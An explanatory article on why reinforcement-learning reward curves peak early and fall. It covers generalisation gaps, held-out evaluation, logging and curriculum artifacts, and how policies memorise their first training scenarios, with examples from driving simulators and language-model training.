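# Early reward peaks and overfitting to initial training scenarios in reinforcement learning

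## Policies, scenarios and the two averages that matter

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train game players, robot controllers, simulated drivers and language models. They usually track training by plotting the agent's average reward against the amount of training so far.

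Sometimes the reward curve rises quickly, peaks early and then falls while training continues. Whoever is running the training then has to decide whether to return to the agent saved at the peak or carry on. The agent at the peak may be the best of the run, but it may only have learned to handle the few situations it had encountered so far, in which case a later, lower-scoring agent could be better.

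Late declines can be steep. On the dishwasher-closing task in *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, runs of a method called DEAS averaged a 97.0% success rate at their best saved copies of the policy and 27.2% at the end. These rates were measured in separate evaluation episodes, 100 per saved copy, so the robot did get worse at the task. A fall in the training curve alone is weaker evidence, because of what that curve averages.

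### A car, its reward and its scenarios

A simulated car must cross road junctions. At each time step, its controller receives an observation (distances to nearby obstacles, the car's speed, the direction of the route) and returns an action (steer, accelerate or brake). The policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines a policy as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so the same policy may drive the same junction differently on two attempts. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

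*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a driving simulator for this kind of research, uses a reward with three parts. At each step, the reward is the distance the car has just advanced along its lane plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. The third part, given at the last step, is +10 if the car reaches its destination and −5 if it hits another vehicle or breaks a traffic rule. The return is the total reward over the episode. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ a little below one. Castro points out that the scores reported on Atari video games, long a standard benchmark, leave out the discount, so the plotted quantity differs from the one the algorithm optimises.

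Returns from different junctions are hard to compare. If we count distance in metres and ignore the speed term, a car that completes a 60-metre crossing receives 60 + 10 = 70, while a car that crashes after 150 metres of a longer route receives 150 − 5 = 145. Li and colleagues compare policies by success rate, the share of episodes in which the car arrives, because road length and traffic density make the reward vary so much between scenes.

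A scenario is one concrete starting situation, with a particular layout, traffic and route. *A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios* (2021) has five basic types of junction scenario, each with a single stream of interacting traffic. Within that scheme, the driving task, the direction of the other cars and some random details vary. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the word "context" for whatever specifies the scenario, and require that it change only between episodes. In many simulators the context is a random seed, a number from which the program builds the scenario, so the same seed gives the same junction.

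The learning algorithm also has a random seed, which governs chance events in training, such as the network's starting weights, and can have a large effect on the results. The experiments in *GzDRL* (2026), a robot-simulation framework, included ten training runs on a hovering task. The learning curves coincided for the five runs that shared a seed but spread widely for the five that had different seeds, with everything else held constant. Each run saved a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, every 50,000 steps, and every checkpoint was tested on the same 20 episodes. A peak in a single run may therefore be an accident of the seed, so it's worth repeating the run with different seeds before drawing conclusions from it.

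### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a scenario, either from a stored collection or from a program that generates new ones.
2. Let the current policy act in it for an episode, and record the observations, actions and rewards.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that actions which led to high returns become more likely.
4. Log the average return of recent episodes, save a checkpoint from time to time, and start again.

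The log in step 4 is the training reward.

Algorithms differ mainly in the data they use for step 3. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects episodes with the current policy, makes several passes of updates over them and then collects new ones. Other algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they continue to use after the policy has changed. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that a count of updates means little unless you know how often the algorithm reused old data.

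Language models go through the same loop. The model is the policy, a prompt is the scenario, and writing one response is the episode. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a program checks the response and sets the reward. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the program may compare the answer with a known one, apply fixed rules or run tests on code the model has written. A mathematics problem in a training set has the same role as a junction on the car's practice route, and a model can become good at its practice problems without becoming equally good at others.

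### Two averages and the gap between them

Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in scenario c, meaning the average over endless repeated episodes in that one scenario. If the car earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, J_c(π) is simply its probability of crossing junction c. RLVR has a close counterpart. In *F-GRPO* (2026) each prompt has a success probability, which we can call μ; a correct response earns R_c and a wrong one earns R_w. The expected return on that prompt is then

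J_c(π) = R_w + (R_c − R_w) · μ

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected return equals μ. With rewards of 1 and −1, it equals 2μ − 1, so a prompt that the model solves three times in four has an expected return of 0.5.

Now suppose that training reuses a fixed pool of N scenarios, each equally often. The training average is

J_train(π) = (1/N) · [J_1(π) + J_2(π) + … + J_N(π)]

The car's owner cares about a different average, taken over all the junctions the car might meet, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs. If p is that distribution of scenarios, then

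J(π) = the expected value of J_c(π) when c is drawn from p

The first average measures success on junctions the car has practised, the second on a junction drawn afresh. Nobody can run every possible junction, so researchers estimate J(π) with held-out scenarios, which they never use to update the policy. Subtracting the held-out average from the training average gives the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_held-out(π)

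An invented example shows why the first average can't replace the second. Two policies have each practised the same four junctions. Policy A crosses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80. Policy B always crosses three of them and crosses the fourth with probability 0.40. Both have a training average of 0.85. On four new junctions, A's probabilities are 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, which average 0.80, and B's are 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, which average 0.45. The table adds policies C and D.

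| Policy | Training average | Held-out average | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Training reward gives no reason to prefer A to B, though A succeeds almost twice as often at new junctions. C has a wider gap than A but is the better car, because it succeeds more often at new junctions. D has no gap because it drives badly at training and new junctions alike. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about a policy that acts at random, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in some games the gap is small only because training and test scores are both poor.

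The gap between training and test performance can still be useful. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmark tasks are often very unlike the eventual use, and that someone moving to a new setting might accept a lower test score for more assurance that performance won't drop far below what training suggested. They advise judging by performance on the test scenarios first and treating the gap as a supplement. That seems right for choosing between two checkpoints of one run, because the aim is to raise the held-out average.

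Real gaps can be large. When Li and colleagues trained their simulated car on a single map, it performed much better there than on the test maps. But the size of a gap also depends on how hard each set is, and the two often differ. In another of their experiments, which used recorded real traffic, the car did slightly better on the test cases than on the training cases once it had more than 100 training cases. People had picked the test cases carefully, while the training cases were raw data, and the researchers suspect that noisy or invalid cases lowered the training score.

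*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, for 20 passes through one set of problems. After the fifth pass, the model's success rate on those problems kept rising, from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its success rate on separate problems stayed at around 72%. The first rate minus the second therefore went from about −3 percentage points to about +5. The negative starting value probably reflects a difference between the two problem sets or in how they were scored. The change of about eight points is more informative, because it shows that the later passes improved the model's score on the training problems but hardly changed its score on the others.

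### Training, validation and test scenarios

Held-out scenarios no longer give an unbiased score once someone has used them to choose a policy. The best of twenty noisy scores is partly luck, and *BiGym 2.0* warns of this bias when a researcher tests about 20 checkpoints and reports the highest result. The remedy is to divide the scenarios into three sets. Researchers update the policy on the training set and use the validation set to choose among policies, including checkpoints of the same run. They use the test set only after the choice is final, to get the score they report.

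Keeping validation and test scenarios separate matters even when every validation scenario is new to the policy. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes a model that beat the leading systems in unseen validation environments but did worse than them in unseen test environments. The researchers suggest that they may have fitted their settings and design choices to that particular set of validation environments. They also think such cases are more common than the literature suggests, because teams with poor test results tend to keep modifying their models until the results improve, which turns the test set into a second validation set.

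Recent work on language models follows the three-way split fairly closely. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) scores the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development tasks, fixes the choice at step 100, and only then runs the final evaluation on 945 tasks. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that work through a computer's command line, uses validation tasks to pick the checkpoint and reserves two versions of a public benchmark for reporting. The same rule applies to the rival methods, so a method that deteriorates late in training is still evaluated on an earlier checkpoint if that one did best in validation.

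A generator of training scenarios can accidentally copy something in the test set, which breaks the separation between training and test sets. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which trained agents on generated games in generated worlds, guarded against this by rejecting any new training game or world that matched one in the validation or test sets. A recoloured copy of a game counted as a match.

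For years, much of the field trained and tested policies on the same environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the game CoinRun to measure the gap between training and test performance, described this practice as customary. Atari games and the robot-control tasks of the MuJoCo physics simulator were both used this way. Atari episodes did begin with a random number of idle moves (30 at most by default), but training and evaluation drew those starts in the same way. When the training and test scenarios are identical, the gap is zero by construction, however narrowly the policy has learned its environment. The practice may also have influenced which methods researchers used. Techniques for limiting overfitting that were routine elsewhere in machine learning remained uncommon in deep reinforcement learning, and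 Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because the techniques brought no visible benefit when the training and test sets were the same.

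## What a training reward curve averages, and how it can peak while the policy improves

Each point on a training reward curve is the average reward of the episodes logged around that time. If later episodes come from different scenarios, the curve can move even though the policy hasn't changed, and it can fall while the policy improves. Simple algebra separates the effect of the change in scenarios from the effect of the change in policy.

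### The policy term and the mix term

Write π_t for the policy at update t, and w_t(c) for the share of the logged episodes that come from scenario c. The shares add up to 1, and together they make up the scenario mix. J_c(π) is still the expected return of policy π in scenario c. Apart from chance variation, the logged reward is

R_t = Σ w_t(c) · J_c(π_t)

where Σ means a sum over all scenarios. By the next update, both the shares and the policy may have changed. The change in the logged reward splits exactly into two parts:

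policy term = Σ w_t(c) · [J_c(π_{t+1}) − J_c(π_t)]

mix term = Σ [w_{t+1}(c) − w_t(c)] · J_c(π_{t+1})

The policy term is the change we would have seen if the mix had stayed the same. The mix term is the change from playing different scenarios. The same split works for two points thousands of updates apart.

The simulated car from earlier gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. At first it trains on only ten junctions. Later its engineers add a junction generator, so that 20% of episodes use the ten initial junctions and 80% use new ones.

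| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the ten initial junctions | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reward on unseen junctions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Share of episodes on the initial junctions | 100% | 20% |
| Share of episodes on fresh junctions | 0% | 80% |
| Logged reward | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The later logged reward is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.52, so the curve has fallen by 0.38. The two terms are

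policy term = 1.00 × (0.80 − 0.90) + 0 × (0.45 − 0.30) = −0.10

mix term = (0.20 − 1.00) × 0.80 + (0.80 − 0) × 0.45 = −0.28

Nearly three-quarters of the fall comes from the harder mix. Meanwhile, the car's reward on unseen junctions has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, so returning to the checkpoint at the peak would give a car that fails at 70% of those junctions instead of 55%.

The policy term is negative here even though the later car is better at new junctions, because the early mix gave those junctions no weight. If we weighted the change in policy by the later mix instead, the policy term would be 0.20 × (−0.10) + 0.80 × 0.15 = +0.10, and the mix term would be −0.48. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but the sign of the policy term depends on which mix we use. To judge the car, we need the mix it will face. If it will only drive through the ten initial junctions, the early checkpoint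 is better.

Real curves also vary from point to point because each point averages a small sample. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair machine-learning code after another model had inserted bugs. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 10 tasks, from a pool of 40 code repositories. Neighbouring points on the reward curve could therefore average results from quite different repositories, and the researchers plotted an eight-step moving average over the raw values.

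### What an unchanged pool rules out

If training reuses a fixed pool of scenarios and each scenario keeps the same weight in the logged average, the mix term is zero. If the curve then falls by more than chance would explain, the policy has become worse at the scenarios in the pool.

Overfitting has the opposite effect. As a policy fits its training scenarios more closely, it earns more reward on them, so the curve rises or stays high while performance elsewhere stalls or drops. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes such a run. A language model wrote code that a verification program checked, and code that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit. Reward on the training attempts kept improving, but reward on a held-out validation set fell behind.

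Overfitting to the first scenarios can explain why the early reward was so high, but it can't by itself explain why the curve later falls. The curve falls only if the mix of scenarios changes or something damages the policy, such as an unstable update or the forgetting of earlier skills. Primacy bias, in which overfitting to early experience impairs later learning, is one form of such damage. The late collapse on the dishwasher task in BiGym 2.0 also looks like damage to the policy.

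Training reward is more informative when scenarios are freshly sampled from an unchanging generator. Each scenario is new to the policy, so the reward directly estimates performance on unseen scenarios, and a lasting fall suggests that this performance is getting worse. In practice, though, how much each scenario counts toward the average can change even when the pool or generator stays the same.

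### Environments that reset together

Simulators that run on graphics processors can play thousands of copies of an environment at once. To update the policy often, researchers let each copy run for only a few steps before every update. Call this number K, and let H be the length of a full episode. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens when K is much smaller than H and all the copies start together:

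1. The first batch of data contains only steps 0 to K − 1 of the episode.
2. The next batch contains only steps K to 2K − 1, and so on through the episode.
3. After about H/K updates, all the copies reach the end and reset together.
4. The following batch again contains only the opening steps.

For the car, one update would use only approaches to the junction, another only the middle of the crossing, and another only exits. Only the ex
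 batches would include the bonus for arriving, so the average reward per batch would rise and fall in a regular cycle whether or not the policy was improving.

The same algebra applies with parts of the episode in place of scenarios. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) prove that the expected return of a short batch is Σ q(φ) · j(φ), where φ is the step at which a copy begins its short run, q(φ) is the share of copies that begin at that step, and j(φ) is the expected return over the next K steps.

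Logging only finished episodes doesn't solve the problem. Lim and Yoo point out that many updates may pass without any episode ending, and that the return of an episode that does end includes rewards earned under earlier policies. With H = 200 and K = 5, one episode spans 40 versions of the policy, so the logged return mixes rewards earned under all of them and lags behind the current policy.

Bharthulwar and colleagues demonstrated the cycle in an artificial task with those lengths. The agent passes through a chain of levels, each with one correct action out of 20. The correct action earns +0.5 and any other earns −0.5. With 512 copies resetting together every 40 updates, training accuracy was erratic and dipped periodically.

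The changing batches also harmed learning. For each level, the researchers compared the agent's current accuracy with its best accuracy so far. The average shortfall was 0.21 when the copies reset together, because the agent lost its skill at early levels while it trained on late ones. The error of the value function, which predicts future reward, also jumped sharply at each mass reset. Its mean squared error exceeded 80, but never passed 2.5 when the researchers spread out the resets. A periodic dip in such a run may therefore reflect both a change in the mix of levels and real forgetting.

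The remedy is to stagger the resets. Before training starts, the program divides the copies into about H/K groups and advances each group by a different multiple of K steps. Every batch then contains steps from the beginning, middle and end of episodes. A copy whose episode ends early waits for the next scheduled group reset. In the artificial task, staggering cut the average shortfall in accuracy from 0.21 to 0.015.

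It also helped on most of the simulated robot tasks the team tried, including stacking cubes and pushing a T-shaped block to a target, where the policies learned faster and performed better by the end of training over ten seeds. It gave no gain on humanoid walking, because walkers fall at unpredictable times, which already breaks up the synchrony.

The benefit depends on K. These are the final rewards on the cube-stacking task, where an episode lasts 100 steps:

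| Steps per update (K) | Resets together | Staggered resets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At K = 100 each batch covers a whole episode, so staggering the resets corrects nothing. Synchronised resets are unlikely to cause a strange curve unless K is a small fraction of H.

### Logs that count finished episodes

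Many training programs log the average return of the episodes that have just finished. Short episodes finish sooner and more often, so they get too much weight in that average.

An invented example shows how this alone can produce an early peak. In it, 160 cars start at the same moment, each in its own copy of the simulator. The true success rate stays at 0.50 because no training takes place. A successful car arrives after 50 steps, while an unsuccessful one gets stuck until the time limit at step 200. Each copy starts a new episode immediately after the last one ends. Every 50 steps, the average over the episodes that have just finished is logged.

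| Step | Successes that finish | Time-outs that finish | Logged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 10 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 45 | 40 | 0.53 |

The log starts at a perfect score because failures take four times as long as successes to appear. The score then drops sharply, fluctuates, and gradually settles near 0.50. In a real run, the policy would also be changing, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for a training failure.

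The bias can also be permanent. Suppose half of the copies always run an easy junction, where the car succeeds in 50 steps, and the other half always run a hard one, where it gets stuck and fails after 200. Every 200 steps, each easy copy adds four successes to the log and each hard copy adds one failure. The logged success rate is therefore 0.80, though the average over copies is 0.50. Because episode lengths depend on the policy, each junction's weight in the logged rate changes as the policy learns.

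Where crashes end episodes early, short episodes tend to be the bad ones, so the bias lowers the average instead. *WIP* (Vinitsky, 2026), an unfinished patch for the driving simulator PufferDrive, addresses this case. Vinitsky explains that the existing code averaged over all completed episodes, so an agent with ten short episodes that ended in infractions counted ten times as much as an agent with one full clean episode. The code also waited until the number of finished episodes reached the number of agents, and a few agents with short episodes could account for much of that number.

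The patch first averages each agent's episodes and then averages across agents. If the ten bad episodes score 0 and the clean one scores 1, the old average is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the new one is 0.50. Some bias remained because slow agents were missing from some reports. A later change in the same series therefore keeps a running average for each agent, in which the newest episode has a weight of 5% and an episode's weight halves after about 14 more episodes. Each agent that has finished at least one episode now contributes equally to every report. The curve responds more slowly to changes in the policy, since the averages still include much of what earlier policies did.

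Evaluation code can have the same flaw. *Evaluation*, a page in the documentation of the curriculum-learning library Syllabus, warns against running several environments in parallel and keeping the first ten episodes to finish, because those will mostly be short. The function described in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* avoids this by setting in advance how many episodes each parallel environment will contribute.

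A reward curve can peak early because of a logging error. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) describes such an error in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments. In one reset mode, the statistics left out the first reward of every episode after the first in each environment. If rewards are positive, this makes the opening episodes of a run look slightly better than later ones. The effect is small in long episodes, but the fault raises no error message.

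### Curricula and changes to the rules

A curriculum deliberately changes the difficulty of the training scenarios, usually from easy to hard. The training curve then reflects both the agent's progress and the scheduled changes in difficulty.

Some curricula get harder as the agent succeeds. *RLVE* (2025) trains language models on generated problems and keeps a range of difficulty levels for each type of problem. When the model's accuracy at the top of the range passes a threshold, the top moves up by one level. The harder problems can hold the average reward down even as the model improves.

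*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) studied a curriculum that repeatedly picks training problems according to how often the current model solves them. If it always picks problems the model solves about half the time, the logged success rate will stay near one half however good the model becomes. When the curriculum moves to problems with a lower success rate, the training curve must drop. In these experiments, moving to somewhat harder problems improved the model, but going further made it worse. The curve would have dropped in both cases.

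*VERIFY-RL* (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, and a small dip in its reward curve shows how hard the causes can be to separate. Over ten passes through the data, mean reward rose from 0.60 to 0.88, out of a possible 1.1. It slipped from 0.76 to 0.74 at the fifth pass, when the curriculum introduced its second-hardest group of problems. The paper attributes the dip to exploration that temporarily disrupted the policy. However, accuracy on the easiest group fell only from 90% to 89%, and adding harder problems would lower the average even if the policy stayed the same, so the change of mix probably accounts for much of the dip.

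Training reward can also rise while the policy gets worse at some problems. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images and text, which was trained on mathematics problems of medium difficulty and then on hard ones. After the switch, training reward rose continuously, while accuracy on the medium problems dropped significantly. The reward curve didn't show this drop because the hard problems had replaced the medium ones in the average.

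Changing the episode rules can have the same effect as introducing new scenarios. Wu and colleagues trained their code-repairing model in three stages, inserting more bugs into the same 40 repositories each time. In the hardest stage, the model could initially take up to 80 turns per episode, where a turn might run a command or edit a file. Episodes lasted 67 turns on average, and 42% reached the limit. After 20 training steps, the researchers cut the limit to 60 turns to save memory. Over the next ten steps, 81% of episodes reached the new limit and the reward dipped.

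The model then learned to work faster. By the end of the run, episodes averaged 45 turns and only 19% reached the limit. The score on held-out tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the checkpoint the researchers selected, then declined with further training. The dip in reward was therefore a poor reason to stop. But reward had already recovered by the selected checkpoint, so this isn't a case of reward staying low while the held-out score climbed.

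The two-term split covers this case if we treat a repository with a 60-turn limit as a different scenario from the same repository with an 80-turn limit. Cutting the limit moved all the weight to the harder version at once, and the policy then improved on it. The published main training curve leaves out the 20 steps under the old limit so that every point within a stage uses the same settings.

A change in the reward formula is harder to correct for. In the easiest stage, Wu and colleagues partly rewarded similarity to the original code. In the later stages, they based half of the reward on recovered performance and half on the share of bugs the model fixed. They note that reward levels before and after this change aren't comparable.

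### Finding the cause of a fall

The most direct test of whether the policy got worse after the peak is to save checkpoints and run the one from the peak and a later one on the same fixed set of scenarios. Both runs need the same reward formula, time limit and number of episodes per scenario. Each scenario then has the same weight in both averages, so any remaining difference comes from the policies or from chance.

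It helps to run this test twice, once on the initial scenarios and once on held-out ones. For the car, the two tests would show a loss of 0.10 on the ten initial junctions and a gain of 0.15 on unseen ones, matching the top two rows of the first table. If the later checkpoint had been worse on both sets, the fall would suggest damaged learning.

If we log the reward and number of episodes for each scenario, we can calculate the policy term and the mix term for scenarios that appear at both points. If every scenario is new, we can use groups of scenarios of similar difficulty instead, but the groups need to be stable. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* found that the difficulty of individual problems, measured by the model's success rate, went both up and down during training. A group defined by current success rate will therefore contain different problems at different times.

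Each of the practical causes also leaves its own traces:

| Possible cause | What to log | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Environments that reset together | The part of the episode that each batch covers | Whether dips recur every H/K updates, and whether staggered resets remove them |
| Too much weight on short episodes | Episode lengths, and finished episodes per environment | Whether the fall remains after averaging within each environment first |
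| A curriculum | Difficulty of the scenarios in each batch | Whether reward falls within a difficulty level or only when the level changes |
| New limits or a new reward formula | The date and content of every change | Whether both checkpoints differ under one set of rules |
| A faulty log | Returns and lengths recorded inside the environment | Whether they match the training program's log |

People rarely make the last of these checks, because a curve that rises as usual seems to prove that the software works. Gou and Lu tested that assumption by inserting faults into the data passed between simulated environments and a training program. When a fault affected up to 10% of values, checking whether the learning curve improved enough caught at most one faulty run in ten. In an extreme case, they replaced every reward with zero on Pendulum, a balancing task where zero is the best possible score.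 The log showed perfect performance, while the policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639. A separate record of episodes, kept at the environment, caught every fault they had placed in the log itself.

Regularly scoring the policy on fixed held-out scenarios during training gives early warning of overfitting. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trained language models to write code with machine-checkable proofs, scored the full held-out set every five steps. On one repair task, training reward began near zero and came almost entirely from partial credit. The share of held-out solutions that passed verification rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, which showed that the later gains were real. The held-out sets contained between 58 and 129 problems, so a change of one percentage point between evaluations meant only one or two problems.

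## How a policy overfits to the scenarios it meets first

A policy that trains on only a few scenarios can earn high reward by recognising each one and repeating what worked there. Early training can also damage the network in ways that later training doesn't repair. This damage is easy to confuse with memorisation because the two often occur in the same runs.

### Why a small pool rewards memorisation

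Suppose the simulated car has a camera and practises at four junctions. The right first move is to wait at two of them and go at the other two. The car should decide based on the traffic, but the camera also picks up irrelevant details, such as billboards, trees and the colours of buildings.

Say there are 1,000 of these details, and each appears at any given junction with probability one half. With four junctions, there is a (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16, chance that a particular detail appears at every junction where the car should wait and at no others. So about 62 of the 1,000 details predict the right move at all four junctions by chance. With ten junctions we'd expect about one such detail, and with 20 almost certainly none. A neural network can also combine details, so a real policy may need many more scenarios than this count suggests.

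Training turns these coincidences into behaviour:

1. The car waits at a junction with a red billboard, and the episode earns a high return.
2. The update makes waiting more likely when the camera sees something similar. It strengthens the response to the traffic and to the billboard, because both were present when waiting paid off.
3. After many updates, the billboard alone can make the car wait. Training reward doesn't suffer, because the billboard is always right within the pool.
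4. The car now acts almost the same way every time, so it visits fewer other states. It rarely meets a case where the billboard and the traffic call for different moves, and nothing corrects the mistake.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in simple simulated tasks. Each random seed fixed one starting state, and they tested every policy on 100 seeds it hadn't trained on. In Thrower, a robot arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. The average return on the test seeds improved from −101 after training on one seed to −75 after two and −53 after five, but training on 100 seeds raised it only to −50.

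In a harder version, with five boxes and a number that identified the right one, policies overfitted even with 100 training seeds. With one training seed, the held-out test score rose slightly at first and then dropped as training continued, so an earlier checkpoint was a better policy than the final one.

To check for memorisation more directly, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the reward. They divided the states into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers, so learning them didn't help on any other seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the scrambled rewards, while agents trained on 100 seeds mostly failed to learn them and followed the true reward instead. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, performance with 100 seeds collapsed only when every region was scrambled.

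The Cartpole scores need careful interpretation, because a policy that keeps the pole up to collect a random positive reward also does well under the real one. Agents can also memorise more than 100 scenarios. In another task, where the agent uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit patch by patch and then named the digit, a larger network memorised random labels for all 10,000 training pictures.

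### Value estimates that identify levels

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and when the observations are images, both usually share one network. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that this sharing also makes the network more likely to memorise its training scenarios.

An example comes from Ninja, one of 16 games with program-generated levels in the Procgen benchmark. Two levels open with the same layout and require the same move, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.99 for each step, so the opening screens are worth 10 × 0.99^24 ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99^50 ≈ 6.1. The opening layout doesn't show how long the level is, so the network can predict both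 values correctly only by recognising the level, for example from its background.

A PPO agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter of two levels a higher value. During an episode, its value estimates rose in an almost straight line as the goal approached, which suggests that it had learned how many steps remained. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line. That agent predicted value less accurately but played unseen levels better.

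Raileanu and Fergus then trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger value errors had better test scores. This is weak evidence on its own, because adding levels could raise both value error and test scores even if the value estimates did not harm the policy.

The researchers' method, DAAC, gives stronger evidence that memorising level lengths to estimate value harms the policy. DAAC puts the value function in a separate network and has the policy network predict the advantage instead, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on the length of the level. After training on 200 levels per game, DAAC scored 31% above PPO on the training levels and 62% above it on the full range of levels. When the researchers kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict value again, test scores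 were worse in the four games they tried.

Training scores can be misleading. In the same comparison, a rival method, phasic policy gradient, had the best training score, 44% above PPO's, but its test score, 52% above PPO's, was lower than DAAC's.

### How a settled policy creates false clues

A policy can also create misleading patterns that weren't originally in its scenarios. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this "policy confounding". In the paper's main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and must go to the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

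At first the agent wanders, so it can't infer the signal from its position and has to remember the colour. Later it settles on one route for green and another for purple. It can then infer the signal from its position, and the network can ignore the memory without losing reward. Position predicts reward only because of this policy. The agent goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so arriving there always earns +1. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

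To break the agent's habit, Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed it from one route to the other. These detours were possible in the original maze, so the test required no new skill. PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled into its routes, while its return in the original maze stayed high.

More varied experience helped prevent this decline. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from a replay buffer, kept performing well on the ice when its buffer held 100,000 experiences. It got worse there when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, because these soon came almost entirely from the settled routes. Keeping 10% of its actions random prevented the decline even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but not in another, where the agent had to collect a key before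 opening a door.

These mazes are tiny, and the experiments don't show how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks. Policy confounding also tends to appear late, once the policy has settled, so it explains a late decline in held-out reward better than a high early score. But Suau and colleagues think the same process could stop a policy from improving further if it settles too soon.

### Why the best policy for the pool can be a poor one elsewhere

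A policy may fail in new scenarios even if it uses the right information. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that feeds the otters in different zoos. The robot can find the otters by looking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map that always shows where they are. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading maps earns the most reward. If it then misreads one in five maps of new zoos, it succeeds only 80% of the time there, less often than if it had looked through the windows.

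The map contains everything the robot needs, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read new ones. Many possible environments fit what it has experienced so far. Write D for that experience, M for one of the possible environments and P(M | D) for the probability of M given D. The expected return of a policy π in the real environment is then

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where the sum runs over the possible environments and J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. The agent has to act without knowing which M is real. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. Here the missing information comes from limited training and not from poor sensors. The policy with the highest expected return may not be the best one in any single environment.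 Looking through windows is never the best method for a robot that can read the map, but it is a good choice for one that can't be sure.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows, losing a point for each wrong guess until it guesses correctly. When a trained DQN agent guessed wrong, it repeated the same guess forever. Suppose an agent thinks a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. If it has no memory of earlier guesses and picks label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. If p(y) is the probability that y is correct, the overall average is Σ p(y)/π(y), which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). In this example, the agent should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time.

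| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | No limit, because it never finishes when the answer is "coat" |
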